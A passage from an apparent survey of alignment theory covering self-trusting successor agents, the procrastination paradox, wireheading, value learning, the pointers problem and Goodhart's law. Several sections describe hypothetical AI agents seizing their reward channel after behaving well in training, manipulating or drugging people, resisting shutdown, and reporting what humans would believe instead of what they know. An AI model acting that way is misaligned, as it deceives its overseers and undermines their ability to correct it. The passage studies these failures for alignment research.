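The simplest solution is to give each successor a weaker system. Let $T_0$ be the standard axioms of set theory, and let each $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus axioms stating that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent using $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, which can approve one that uses $T_5$. As Fallenstein and Soares note, this agent can rewrite itself only seven times. Starting from an infinite index does not help, because each successor needs a smaller index and any descending sequence of such indices ends.

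Each step down also reduces mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after every cut. The player wins with any strategy. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, can prove this for a hydra of any given height, but not for all heights together. The general proof becomes possible after adding axioms which state that Peano arithmetic's own proofs are true. Under this scheme, every successor can therefore prove less than its maker, although the point of building one was to gain ability.

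Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also looked for sequences that never run out, in which $T_0$ proves that $T_1$ is reliable, $T_1$ proves that $T_2$ is, and so on. The plain version fails because $T_0$ can turn any of its own proofs into a proof in $T_1$ by raising every index by one. In accepting whatever $T_1$ proves, $T_0$ therefore accepts whatever it proves itself, and Löb's theorem applies again. Herreshoff's "waterfall" blocks this translation by having $T_n$ accept the proofs of $T_{n+1}$ only if the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. Any particular number can be checked in a finite time, and every number passes if set theory is consistent. But no theory in the sequence can prove that all of them pass, so none can carry out the translation. The drawback is that every theory in the sequence proves something false, namely that some number fails and set theory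 is therefore inconsistent.

Parametric polymorphism, which is Fallenstein's idea, lets every agent in the line use one theory, $T_\kappa$. The symbol $\kappa$ stands for a whole number that the theory does not specify. The new axioms have the form

$$\kappa > 0 \;\to\; \big(\Box_{T_\kappa}\varphi \to \varphi[\kappa - 1]\big)$$

where $\varphi[\kappa-1]$ is $\varphi$ with $\kappa - 1$ in place of $\kappa$. If a successor proves that its plan is safe for $\kappa$ steps, its maker may conclude that the plan is safe for $\kappa - 1$ steps. The maker's own action takes up one step, so this is just enough, with some bookkeeping, to prove the whole plan safe for $\kappa$ steps.

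The theory is consistent because it holds for every value of $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is 0, the new axioms require nothing. If the theory holds when $\kappa$ is *n*, then everything it proves is true at *n*, which is what the axioms require when $\kappa$ is *n* + 1. An outside observer can therefore conclude that the agents are safe for any number of steps. But it is unclear what $\kappa$ would mean to the agent, or what believing such a theory would involve.

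Weaver replaces provability with assertibility, where a sentence is assertible if a perfect rational justification for it exists. Weaver's axioms allow the step from *A* to "*A* is assertible" but omit the general rule for the reverse step, since that rule would affirm every justification at once, including any that relied on the rule. They also drop the law of excluded middle for statements about assertibility. With these restrictions, a system can prove that everything it proves is assertible. Weaver then changes the conditions for acting so that whenever a sentence permits an action, the statement that the sentence is assertible permits it too. This lets the machine act on its assistant's report without checking the proof.

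Delegating action is harder, as Weaver acknowledges, because the first agent has to approve every judgement the second might make. One solution is to let the second agent prove things but never act. The other introduces an endless series of constants in which each is one larger than the next:

$$\kappa_1 = \kappa_2 + 1, \qquad \kappa_2 = \kappa_3 + 1, \qquad \ldots$$

The first agent must show that *G* is assertible $\kappa_1$ times over (assertible that it is assertible, and so on), the second $\kappa_2$ times over, and so on, with each number smaller than the last. Ordinary whole numbers cannot decrease forever, but any finite set of the equations relating these numbers is consistent, so the whole set is consistent too. Weaver suggests thinking of $\kappa_1$ as some unspecified very large number, and doubts that the problem as posed has any standard solution. Such an agent proves only that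 *G* is assertible many times over, not *G* itself.

### The procrastination paradox

A puzzle that Yudkowsky published in 2013 shows why a consistent theory that let each agent trust the next completely would be dangerous.

Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button, or it can do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. Fallenstein and Soares have the agent reason that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a sound argument that the button will get pressed later anyway. The agent concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it need not press it now. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

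Each version of the agent correctly understands how the next one will reason, and all the versions agree. But each relies on the next to press the button, and there is no last version to press it. An agent that defers completely to its future self may therefore get nothing done.

The informal argument does not depend on the details of formal proof. Fallenstein and Soares report that different versions of it defeat two attempts to avoid the Löbian obstacle, including a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities in place of proofs.

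The obstacle is therefore useful in one way. An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, has to press the button itself because it cannot prove that its later self will. Fallenstein and Soares call the obstacle "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox", and they require that any good solution to the obstacle not bring the paradox back.

The problem depends on there being no deadline. With a deadline, the last agent would have to press the button, and the one before it could safely rely on that. Nobody has infinitely many chances to press a button, but an agent that expects to exist indefinitely has no known deadline. A person would also see at once that always putting off the task means never doing it. A theory of trust that misses this leaves out part of sound reasoning, and it may fail elsewhere in less obvious ways.

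### Between the two failures

Fallenstein and Soares's 2015 survey describes both failures and the partial solutions then known. Their 2014 paper shows how one solution works. Its agent has a default action and a component that suggests alternatives, each with a proof that it would do at least as well as the default. Nobody needs to trust this component, because the agent checks every proof and takes the default if none is valid. The question is whether the agent can approve a successor built the same way.

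It can if its goal has a suitable form. Fallenstein had found an infinite upward sequence of theories that prove only true statements. Each theory accepts the next one's proofs of claims of the form "for every time *t*, such-and-such holds up to *t*", where a finite calculation settles each case. One example is "for every time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world up to *t*". "The button eventually gets pressed" does not have this form, because no finite wait can prove it false.

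Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that value many outcomes over time, provided that later utility counts for less and the total weight on the future is finite. Events after a late enough date then make almost no difference, so the agent can compare two plans by calculating up to that date and allowing for the small remainder. Their agent can approve an indefinite series of rewrites without having to use a weaker theory each time. But it cannot have a goal like the button agent's, where delay does not reduce utility.

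Parametric polymorphism avoids the paradox in a different way. Suppose the goal is that someone presses the button within $\kappa$ steps. The agent must prove that its plan works for every $\kappa$, including 0, and waiting fails when $\kappa = 0$. That case is not a problem for a safety goal, because any plan is safe for zero steps.

By 2015 both problems had solutions, and *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* discusses what else would be desirable, including trust in copies. Under these schemes an agent can hand over to a suitable successor, but knowing that an exact copy of itself performed a calculation is still not enough for it to accept the result, which is the same difficulty as in the case of Weaver's assistant.

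*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) uses HOL4, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, to implement the principle that if a sentence is provable, it is true. This does not contradict Löb's theorem, because the paper assumes the existence of a large cardinal, which is an infinite set so big that the usual axioms cannot prove there is one. Fallenstein and Kumar use that assumption to build a model of the system inside itself. Extending the work to model polymorphism, a relative of Fallenstein's earlier idea, requires an infinite hierarchy of such assumptions.

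According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the implementation ran into difficulties that the theory had not revealed, the most important of which came from HOL's own treatment of types. An outside reviewer, whose comments MIRI later answered, objected that the paper was motivated by self-updating programs but didn't work through a concrete example of one. The objection is fair, because the work showed that a machine could check this kind of reasoning, but no program had yet used it to change itself.

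More recent work on self-improvement also stops short of full certification. Because of the Löbian obstacle, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

### Proving that a proof will exist

In May 2025 James Payor returned to the problem in *Working through a small tiling result*. A program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program as its successor. It should accept the chocolate and a wide range of successors, but every later successor must accept the chocolate too.

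Call a program good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. The natural design accepts a successor *Y* whenever *T* proves that *Y* is good. To accept a copy of itself, the program would have to prove that it is good, which means proving, for every *Y*,

$$\Box\,\text{good}(Y) \to \text{good}(Y)$$

Let *Y* be a program that refuses chocolate. *T* proves that *Y* is not good, so the formula amounts to the claim that *T* never proves a falsehood about *Y*. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this claim only if *T* is inconsistent.

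Payor changes the definition. A program is now good* if it takes the chocolate and if, for each successor it accepts, *T* proves that this successor is good*. The program accepts *Y* whenever *T* proves that *Y* is good*. To approve a copy of itself, it has to prove, for every *Y*,

$$\Box\,\text{good*}(Y) \to \Box\,\text{good*}(Y)$$

which is trivially true. Payor's explanation is that the original program was trying to show, in a proof of fixed length, that future proofs of every length would be trustworthy. The new one shows only that whenever a successor comes along, there will be a proof that the successor is safe.

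The new program accepts the original and every successor that the original accepted. It still rejects some harmless programs, such as one that accepts a successor once it proves that a proof of the successor's goodness exists. It also never proves that every later program in the chain will take the chocolate. An outsider who believes that *T* proves only truths can conclude this, but the program cannot. Payor calls the method brittle and credits the idea to a commenter who had proposed it thirteen years earlier.

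The method depends on requiring each program to take the chocolate itself. Suppose instead that a program counts as good if it presses a button *or* passes the task to a successor that *T* proves good. A program that always passes the task to a copy of itself is then good if *T* proves it good. By Löb's theorem, *T* does prove it good, so the method approves an agent that never presses the button.

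### Goals with a fixed threshold

All these agents accept any action that meets a preset standard. The action must achieve *G*, reach a certain level of expected utility, or do at least as well as a default. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observed that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents are not utility maximizers. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already explained why meeting a threshold is a poor substitute for maximizing utility.

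An agent that requires an expected utility of 20 could take an action certain to yield 100. But it would be equally satisfied with a lottery that had a 30% chance of gaining 100, a 60% chance of nothing and a 10% chance of losing 100, because the lottery's expected utility is 20. An agent that instead accepts any improvement on its current plan does little better. If it is trying to save humanity from an asteroid and its current plan is to do nothing, it may adopt the first improvement it finds, which might be to save a thousand people and then shut down.

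Uncertainty causes a further problem, because an untrusted component that suggests actions can do harm by withholding evidence. In pure logic, it can do no worse than withhold a good proof. For example, an agent that requires an expected utility of 20 will accept a bet on a fair coin that pays 50 for heads and 10 for tails, since the bet is worth 30 on average. If the coin has already landed tails, the bet is worth only 10, but a component that knows this can get the agent to accept by withholding the result. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's remedy was to make the successor observe every uncertain quantity before it acts, which is seldom possible.

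Later work went in two directions. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. Nada Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* keeps the demand for proof but applies it to changes that running software makes to itself.

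## Pointing a stronger agent at one's values: wireheading and the pointers problem

The proof-based agents of 2013 to 2015 had explicitly written goals, so an agent could copy its goal into its successor. People cannot do this with their own values. They could instead build a successor that learns what they want, and the simplest way to teach it is to reward it.

### The reward button

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, learns what to do from a reward signal it receives through its environment. Suppose people reward AIXI by pressing a button whenever it does something they like. MIRI's *Robust Delegation* points out that AIXI will use its intelligence to get control of the button, which researchers call wireheading. This can be very hard to anticipate, because a system that understands its situation may behave as intended during training and seize the button only after deployment.

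Moving the button into a box inside the agent does not help. The box could compute which rewards people would want to give and penalize any attempt to modify it. But the agent still aims for a high output from the box, so it gains by finding a way to disable the penalty and fix the output at its maximum.

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) argues that reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, and that people do not share this goal. Dewey's alternative, the observation-utility agent, runs the predicted outcome of each plan through the utility function it has now. The two agents score an action $a$ differently:

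$$\text{reward maximizer: } \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, r(o) \qquad\qquad \text{observation-utility agent: } \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $r(o)$ is the number the box will put out if outcome $o$ happens, and $U(o)$ is the score the agent's present function gives to that outcome. Suppose a cleaning robot's box puts out 1 for a clean kitchen and 0 for a dirty one, and rewiring would make it put out 10 whether or not the kitchen is clean. The reward maximizer expects 1 from cleaning and 10 from rewiring, so it rewires the box. The observation-utility agent's present function gives 0 to a dirty kitchen with a rewired box in it, so that agent cleans.

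The same reasoning applies to the utility function itself. An agent that judged the future by whatever function it would have then could install one that every outcome satisfies. An agent that judges by its present function expects a later self with a different function to work towards the wrong things, so it has a reason to keep its present one.

People disagree about how far the argument applies to real systems. A commenter on one of Demski's posts objected that it concerns agents like AIXI, which reason explicitly about reward, whereas a trained system may never come to care about reward. Demski replied that feedback on outputs cannot distinguish a system that has taken on the intended goal from one that has learned to predict the feedback. Training will not remove the second kind, because it scores very well on that feedback. This reply shows that wireheading is possible in trained systems,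 but not that it is likely.

### Learning what people want

Dewey's design still needs a utility function. The agent can learn one, starting from a human-specified prior over possible utility functions. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter suggested a version of this in *Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning*, where the agent treats reward as evidence about the true utility function rather than as the thing to maximize. A constraint on the agent's actions removes its incentive to wirehead. The constraint refers only to the agent's beliefs, so nobody has to list which actions count as wireheading.

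An agent that learns what humans want must also be able to identify humans, and Demski and Garrabrant warn that merely decent object recognition could bring wireheading back. For instance, if the agent counts anything that looks like a smiling person as a satisfied human, it could meet its goal by putting up a wall of photographs.

An agent that does locate the humans may still want to change them, which Demski and Garrabrant call the human manipulation problem. They imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking more of it. Suppose the agent's goal is to satisfy whatever a person ends up wanting. It might score 3 out of 10 by helping with the person's present wants, but 10 by administering the drug, because it could satisfy a drugged person's wants completely.

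*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) traces such behaviour to a difference between learning values and learning facts. An agent that is learning values already has some, and these affect how willing it is to learn new ones and how likely it is to interfere with the process. Armstrong solves the problem for agents that hold a probability distribution over utility functions, though this design may be too restrictive. In the drug case, the agent must not treat what the person wants afterwards as evidence of what they wanted before. Van Fraassen's critics made the same point about a drug that makes people confident they can fly.

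### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, assuming that the person acts at least roughly optimally to get that reward. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find two flaws in using it to align a robot with a person. First, if the robot adopts the reward function it infers, then watching someone get their morning coffee will teach it to want coffee for itself. Second, a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot less than one who explains the steps and shows it where the spare coffee is.

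Their remedy is a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward. The reward function depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a prior over $\theta$ and learns from what the human does. Because they share the same reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without a separate reward for either.

In one example, the human and the robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so that staples are worth slightly more. If the human makes the items she likes best, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers only that $\theta$ is below 0.5, acts on the average of the remaining possibilities, 0.25, and makes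 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 1, but the robot concludes that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

Two staples followed by 90 staples are worth $92(1-\theta)$, while one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51. She should therefore make one of each when $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5.

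Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot estimated the reward better from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations that earned as much reward as possible. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solved larger games, including a cooking task in which the human sometimes waits because picking up an ingredient would mislead the robot about the recipe. According to its discussion section, this is still far from alignment in the real world.

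Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their problem with the economists' principal–agent problem, in which employees have desires of their own. A robot's misalignment, they argue, comes entirely from not knowing the reward function, since "if we could characterize the correct reward function, we could program it". The game assumes that the human does know it, because she observes $\theta$ at the start and chooses her actions in light of it. Demski and Garrabrant's toddler has no fixed $\theta$ to communicate, so the game's solution gives the adult helper no guidance. The same problem arises between adults and an AI that understands the world far better than they do. The solution also assumes that both players can follow a joint strategy agreed in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible in reality.

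### Why behaviour does not settle preferences

Even a learner that could predict everything a person would ever do could not deduce what they want. To show this, Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* models a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what they want, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all their biases. The learner sees only the behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$.

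Suppose Ann buys a cake whenever she passes the bakery. She may be a perfect planner who wants to do exactly what she does. She may want nothing at all and have a planner that produces this behaviour regardless of the reward. Or she may be a perfectly bad planner who hates cake and always does the opposite of what would serve her. All three accounts fit everything Ann does, and any other reward function would fit too if paired with a suitable planner.

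One would normally reject such accounts by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account. Any account that fits must contain enough information to reproduce Ann's behaviour, and these three contain little else, so they are among the simplest there are. A sensible account, in which Ann likes cake but would also like to be healthy and has weak willpower, has an equally troublesome twin. Define $-p$ as the planner that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its opposite. Then

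$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

The twin fits equally well, is about as simple, and reverses everything Ann wants. These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Their evidence is that human irrationality takes a lot of detail to describe. In one experiment, having people think about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would have to include the strength of this bias in every such case.

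People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as rational, which observation alone cannot supply. A commenter on Demski's post suggested that these could come from self-knowledge, since someone who knows that they value happiness will naturally model others the same way, and would find it odd to suppose that others value unhappiness and pursue it badly. This explains where an assumption could come from, but one is still needed. A language model can learn many judgements about people's wants and mistakes from human writing. But treating that writing as testimony about what people want, and not as more behaviour to explain, is also a normative assumption.

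### Stable pointers and feedback from elsewhere

Demski and Garrabrant conclude from these cases that a capable agent will try to hack whatever one marks as the true repository of value. They want a stable pointer to value, an indirect reference to what someone values that gives the agent no reason to tamper with the thing referred to. They do not have one, but they think the way the feedback is arranged matters a great deal, drawing on *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017).

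Everitt and colleagues distinguish the true reward in each state of the world from the reward the agent observes there. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that it observes the maximum reward. Even a robot that wanted the true reward could not tell whether the shower's reward is false, or whether the reward for baking cakes is false and the shower really is wonderful. Every hypothesis about the true reward has a mirror image that swaps good and bad but predicts the same observations, so a strategy that does well under one does badly under the other. Everitt and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the worst-case loss of any strategy is at least half that of the worst possible strategy.

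In ordinary reinforcement learning, feedback about a state comes only from that state, so a faulty one can vouch for itself. In what they call decoupled reinforcement learning, the agent can also get feedback about a state while it is somewhere else. Suppose the true rewards are 0.8 for the kitchen, 0.5 for the garden and 0 for the shower, and that only the shower gives false reports:

| Where the robot is | Report on kitchen | Report on garden | Report on shower |
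|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Garden | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shower | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With standard feedback, the robot gets only each place's report on itself, which is 0.8 for the kitchen, 0.5 for the garden and 1 for the shower, so the shower looks best. With decoupled feedback, it gets the whole table. If it knows that at most one place gives false reports, it can take the majority value in each column and recover all three true values. To withstand $q$ faulty places by majority vote, it needs reports on each place from at least $2q+1$ places.

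Of the methods they compare, Everitt and colleagues judge learning values from stories and semi-supervised reinforcement learning the safest because of how their feedback works. Stories, for example, describe situations from outside. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is less safe because the robot might systematically misread a human action in one state as a wish to stay there.

Decoupling works against a fault confined to a few places. It helps much less if the agent can corrupt most of the sources, and not at all if the agent wants the reports themselves to be high. It also gives the source of the reports no more knowledge. Demski and Garrabrant want to put the original, weaker agent into the feedback loop in the right way, but that agent does not know enough to evaluate everything its successor might do.

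Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) considers several ways to remove the incentive to manipulate people. An AI could serve only what a person wants at this moment, or wanted a moment ago, since nothing it does now can change that. Its goal would then shift whenever the person's wants did. Alternatively, it could serve what the person wanted when they switched it on. That goal is more stable, but the AI might then stop the person from changing their mind or shutting it down.

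Another proposal, which Demski thinks originated with Armstrong, is to have the AI plan as though its actions could not influence people's values. This requires deciding which influences count as manipulation, since advice also changes what people want. The AI's plans might also make no sense in the real world. Suppose Sally and Ben are equally easy to sway and hear the same message, but the AI must assume that Sally is immune. It will then plan for them to react differently, when in fact they will react alike. Demski doubts that a perfect solution exists if manipulation is always possible.

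### Values that refer to a model

Now suppose the AI isn't trying to manipulate anyone. It shows a person pictures of several possible worlds and asks which they prefer. In one of these worlds, a genocide is under way in a remote country, but it hardly appears in the pictures, so the person ranks that world highly. If the person sees mass graves in news photographs and ranks that world lower, the AI may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news.

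People care about how the world is, not only about how it looks to them. But they have to infer the things they care about, such as trees or other people's happiness, from what they see and hear. Such inferred quantities are called latent, or hidden, variables. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth claims that a person's values are a function of the latent variables in that person's own model of the world.

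An AI trying to serve those values needs to know what the hidden variables correspond to in reality or in its own model. If it adopts the human's model, its predictions will be as poor as the human's. If it keeps its own, better model, the things the human cares about may not appear in it. Wentworth calls finding this correspondence, and saying what would make it correct, the pointers problem, and considered it the main conceptual barrier to alignment. His argument uses an ideal Bayesian agent in place of a human, so the problem does not depend on human irrationality.

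Watching behaviour cannot solve it either. A person who maximizes expected utility has to act on estimates. If $X$ stands for the hidden variables, $o$ for what the person observes and $a$ for an action, then the utility function

$$U'(o,a) = E[\,U(X) \mid o, a\,]$$

leads to exactly the same choices as $U$, although it refers only to observations and actions. Somebody who wants a friend who vanished ten years ago to have lived happily therefore behaves just like somebody who wants only to have good reason to think so. An AI that serves the second wish could satisfy it with a forged letter.

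Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures also has problems, because they cannot foresee all of an action's effects and may lack the concepts to understand it. Wentworth notes that genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern person's understanding of the world.

Peter de Blanc described a version of the problem for a single agent in 2011. An agent whose goal refers to the entities in its model of the world may replace that model with a better one, in which the goal is no longer well defined. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model. The diamond maximizer of the first section would face such a crisis if its new physics had no atoms. De Blanc suggested finding a mapping between the states of the old and new models that makes the two behave as similarly as possible, then using it to carry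 the utilities across. For example, suppose the old model had only the states "hot" and "cold". If a temperature in the new model behaves 70% like "hot", it gets 70% of the value of "hot" plus 30% of the value of "cold".

### Translating values, or trusting a better judge

Wentworth thinks that many hidden variables correspond to something in the world. "Tree" refers to a pattern found all over the Earth, and even an alien with very different concepts could notice that examining one tree gives information about others. Other variables, such as ghosts, correspond to nothing. A person who wants ghosts to be happy has no problem if they would drop the wish on learning that there are none. Demski therefore considers a harder case, in which people justify honesty, diligence and not murdering their relatives by the need to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. On learning that there are no ghosts,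 they might keep these values without the justification, abandon all of them, or try to work out which they would have come to hold anyway. They would not trust their first reaction, and would want help thinking it through.

This is why Demski is wary of treating the problem purely as one of translation. There may be no good translation, and if so, an AI should not just use the least bad one. For example, many psychologists think depression is a set of symptoms that reinforce each other rather than a single hidden condition. An AI that modelled the symptoms in detail might have no variable for depression, even though the people it served wanted to be rid of their depression. It should not fall back on their cruder model or try to convince them that they are cured.

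Demski answers that people can have a concept without thinking they are its best judge. Most people, for example, would trust a leading psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed somebody is over their own. An AI should therefore pursue people's values using models that, by people's own standards, track what they care about. This makes the problem one of deference, similar to the one Dorst and colleagues address with Total Trust. But their theorems concern whether the trustor expects the trustee's estimate of a quantity to be more accurate, and for a hidden variable, what counts as accurate is partly up to the trustor.

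Another reply is that a capable AI will know what people mean by their words. Language models have strengthened this reply, since they now easily handle ordinary talk of happiness or depression. But an AI can know what someone means without acting on it. If training rewards an AI for getting a person to approve a reactor design, it may understand that the person wants a safe reactor and still supply one whose dangers the person will not notice.

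The Alignment Research Center took up this gap in its December 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. Its main example is an AI that guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. Suppose they train the AI to answer questions about the diamond, using cases they can check. In those cases, an AI that reports what it knows will give the same answers as one that predicts what a person would believe from the video. The answers differ only when somebody has tampered with the camera, which is when people need the AI to report what it knows.

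### What an agent avoids by trusting its future self

An agent that relies on its own later self avoids several of these difficulties, because it can pass on its utility function without being able to describe it. It does not have to infer its values from its behaviour or pick itself out from the rest of the world. Demski and Garrabrant therefore say that the problem of loading values into an agent arises more directly when building a separate successor.

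Ontological crises remain a problem, since any agent that keeps learning may outgrow the concepts that define its goal. An agent still unsure what it values could also still steer its learning towards the values that are easiest to satisfy. Trust between earlier and later selves does not prevent wireheading either. A reward maximizer has every reason to trust a later self that will seize its reward button, since both want the same thing, but seizing the button fails the people who built the agent.

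## Four ways a proxy fails under optimization, 2017 to 2018

A trustor that cannot state its goal exactly can instead give its trustee a proxy, a measurable quantity to optimize. For example, a school that wants its pupils to learn might reward teachers for test scores.

Any such proxy is subject to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, he remarked that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them for control. The popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it to Keith Hoskin and credits Marilyn Strathern with making it famous.

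In December 2017 Garrabrant proposed that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms. Suppose a basketball coach has to pick players by height alone. The tallest candidate is probably not the best player, because height is only part of ability (regressional Goodhart). Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk (extremal). Putting the team in high heels would make the players taller without making them any better (causal). Candidates who find out how the coach chooses may lie about their height (adversarial).

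*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave each type a simple formal model. Demski and Garrabrant then used the four types to explain why a small error in stating a goal can become a large one when a stronger agent pursues it. Below, $V$ is the goal and $U$ is the proxy.

### Regressional Goodhart

Suppose the proxy is the goal plus random error:

$$U = V + X$$

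Let $V$ and $X$ be independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. An option that scores $U = 4$ probably has a high $V$, but it probably also had a lucky $X$. Since the two vary equally, each accounts for half the score on average, so the expected value of $V$ is 2. With variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$, the general formula is

$$E[V \mid U] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\,U$$

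An option that scores 4 is still a better bet than one that scores 3, which has an expected value of 1.5. Someone who takes the scores at face value makes the right choice here, but on average gets less value than they expected.

Smith and Winkler (2006) described this disappointment in decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst makes an unbiased estimate of each, with a standard deviation of 1. But the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option should expect its value to fall 0.85 short of the estimate. The gap grows with the number of options. A trustor that tests a hundred successor designs and keeps the best scorer should expect it to fall well short of its score.

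The remedy is to use the formula, which gives a Bayes estimate by pulling each score towards the typical values of $V$. This can change which option is chosen, as well as the forecast of its value. If the score of 4 comes from a noisier test, with an error variance of 3, that option's expected value is only 1, and the option that scores 3 is better.

Demski and Garrabrant give a more dramatic case, in which the Bayes estimate removes nearly all the noise. $V$ is again normal with variance 1, but $U$ is either $V + 10$ or $V - 10$, with even odds. Suppose one option scores 9.2 and another −8.5. For the first, $V$ is either −0.8 or 19.2. Since 19.2 is practically impossible under this distribution, $V$ is almost certainly −0.8. The same reasoning gives 1.5 for the second option, which is therefore the better one.

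An agent can use Bayes estimates to correct for a proxy's errors only if its hypotheses include the true pattern of errors (realizability). Suppose the errors are +12 or −12, but the agent is certain they are +10 or −10. An option worth −0.5 may score 11.5, and one worth 0.5 may score −11.5. The agent estimates their values at 1.5 and −1.5, picks the worse option, and gets 2 less than it expected. Bayes estimates are also often impractical to compute.

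In 2018 Demski and Garrabrant nevertheless called this the type that seems easiest to beat: "just use Bayes!" Demski withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. A Bayesian with a wrong prior can keep overestimating without ever learning to correct the error. On this view, an agent needs calibration, meaning that nobody could improve its estimates by systematically shifting those of a given size up or down. Some learning methods guarantee calibration in the long run without assuming realizability. But they learn it from experience, so they offer little protection for extreme values that the agent has rarely met.

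### Extremal Goodhart

The next mechanism operates at extreme values. Optimization pushes the proxy beyond the range in which anyone observed its connection with the goal, and outside that range the connection is different.

Garrabrant's model starts with $U$ and $V$ as correlated normal variables and then excludes every point beyond a certain distance from the centre. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the distance is 5. In ordinary samples $V$ averages 0.8 times $U$, so choosing a higher $U$ brings a higher $V$. This trend line reaches the boundary at about $U = 3.9$ and $V = 3.1$. Beyond that, a higher $U$ requires a lower $V$: at most 2.2 when $U$ is 4.5, at most 1 when $U$ is 4.9, and 0 when $U$ is 5. As a search draws more samples and keeps the one with the highest $U$, $V$ will rise for a while and then fall back to zero.

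Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. In model insufficiency, one relationship holds everywhere, but the proxy is a simplification that fits only the observed range. Suppose a drug's benefit at dose $d$ is $10d - d^2$. A straight line of about $9.5d$ would fit trials with doses up to 1 quite well. But it predicts a benefit of 95 at a dose of 10, where the true benefit is zero, and higher doses do harm. In a change of regime, the relationship changes beyond some boundary. Wind speed depends on height differently above the atmospheric boundary layer than near the ground, so a formula that is exactly right for low altitudes fails higher up. More precise data from the observed range could in principle reveal the drug's curve, but data from below the boundary layer might not reveal what happens above it, however much is collected.

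This failure is bad for someone relying on a stronger optimizer, because a weaker one may never leave the familiar range. A trustor could test a weaker trustee for years, see the proxy and the goal rise together, and get no warning of how the proxy could fail with a more capable one.

A Bayesian agent with a good enough prior would allow for the danger. But Demski and Garrabrant doubt that anyone can trust a prior to foresee the flaws in proposals that a powerful search has selected for looking good under that prior. Human judgement would fail in the same way, so a trustee that judged value exactly as a person does would still have the problem. *AISC team report* adds that the best-looking actions usually lie far from the data, where the agent must rely most on its prior.

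Giving the agent several candidate goals and having it maximize the average doesn't help much either. Suppose the agent has 100 grams of wire and thinks people are equally likely to want paperclips or staples. A paperclip takes 1 gram and a staple slightly more. If an object that serves as both takes 1.6 grams, the agent will make about 62 of those, which is good on either hypothesis. If it takes 2.5 grams, the agent could make only 40, so it will make 100 paperclips instead, for an expected value of 50, and nothing for people who want staples. A commenter on Demski's post replied that this depends on value growing in proportion to resources. If the first few staples matter far more than the rest, the agent will make some of each.

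### Optimizing less hard

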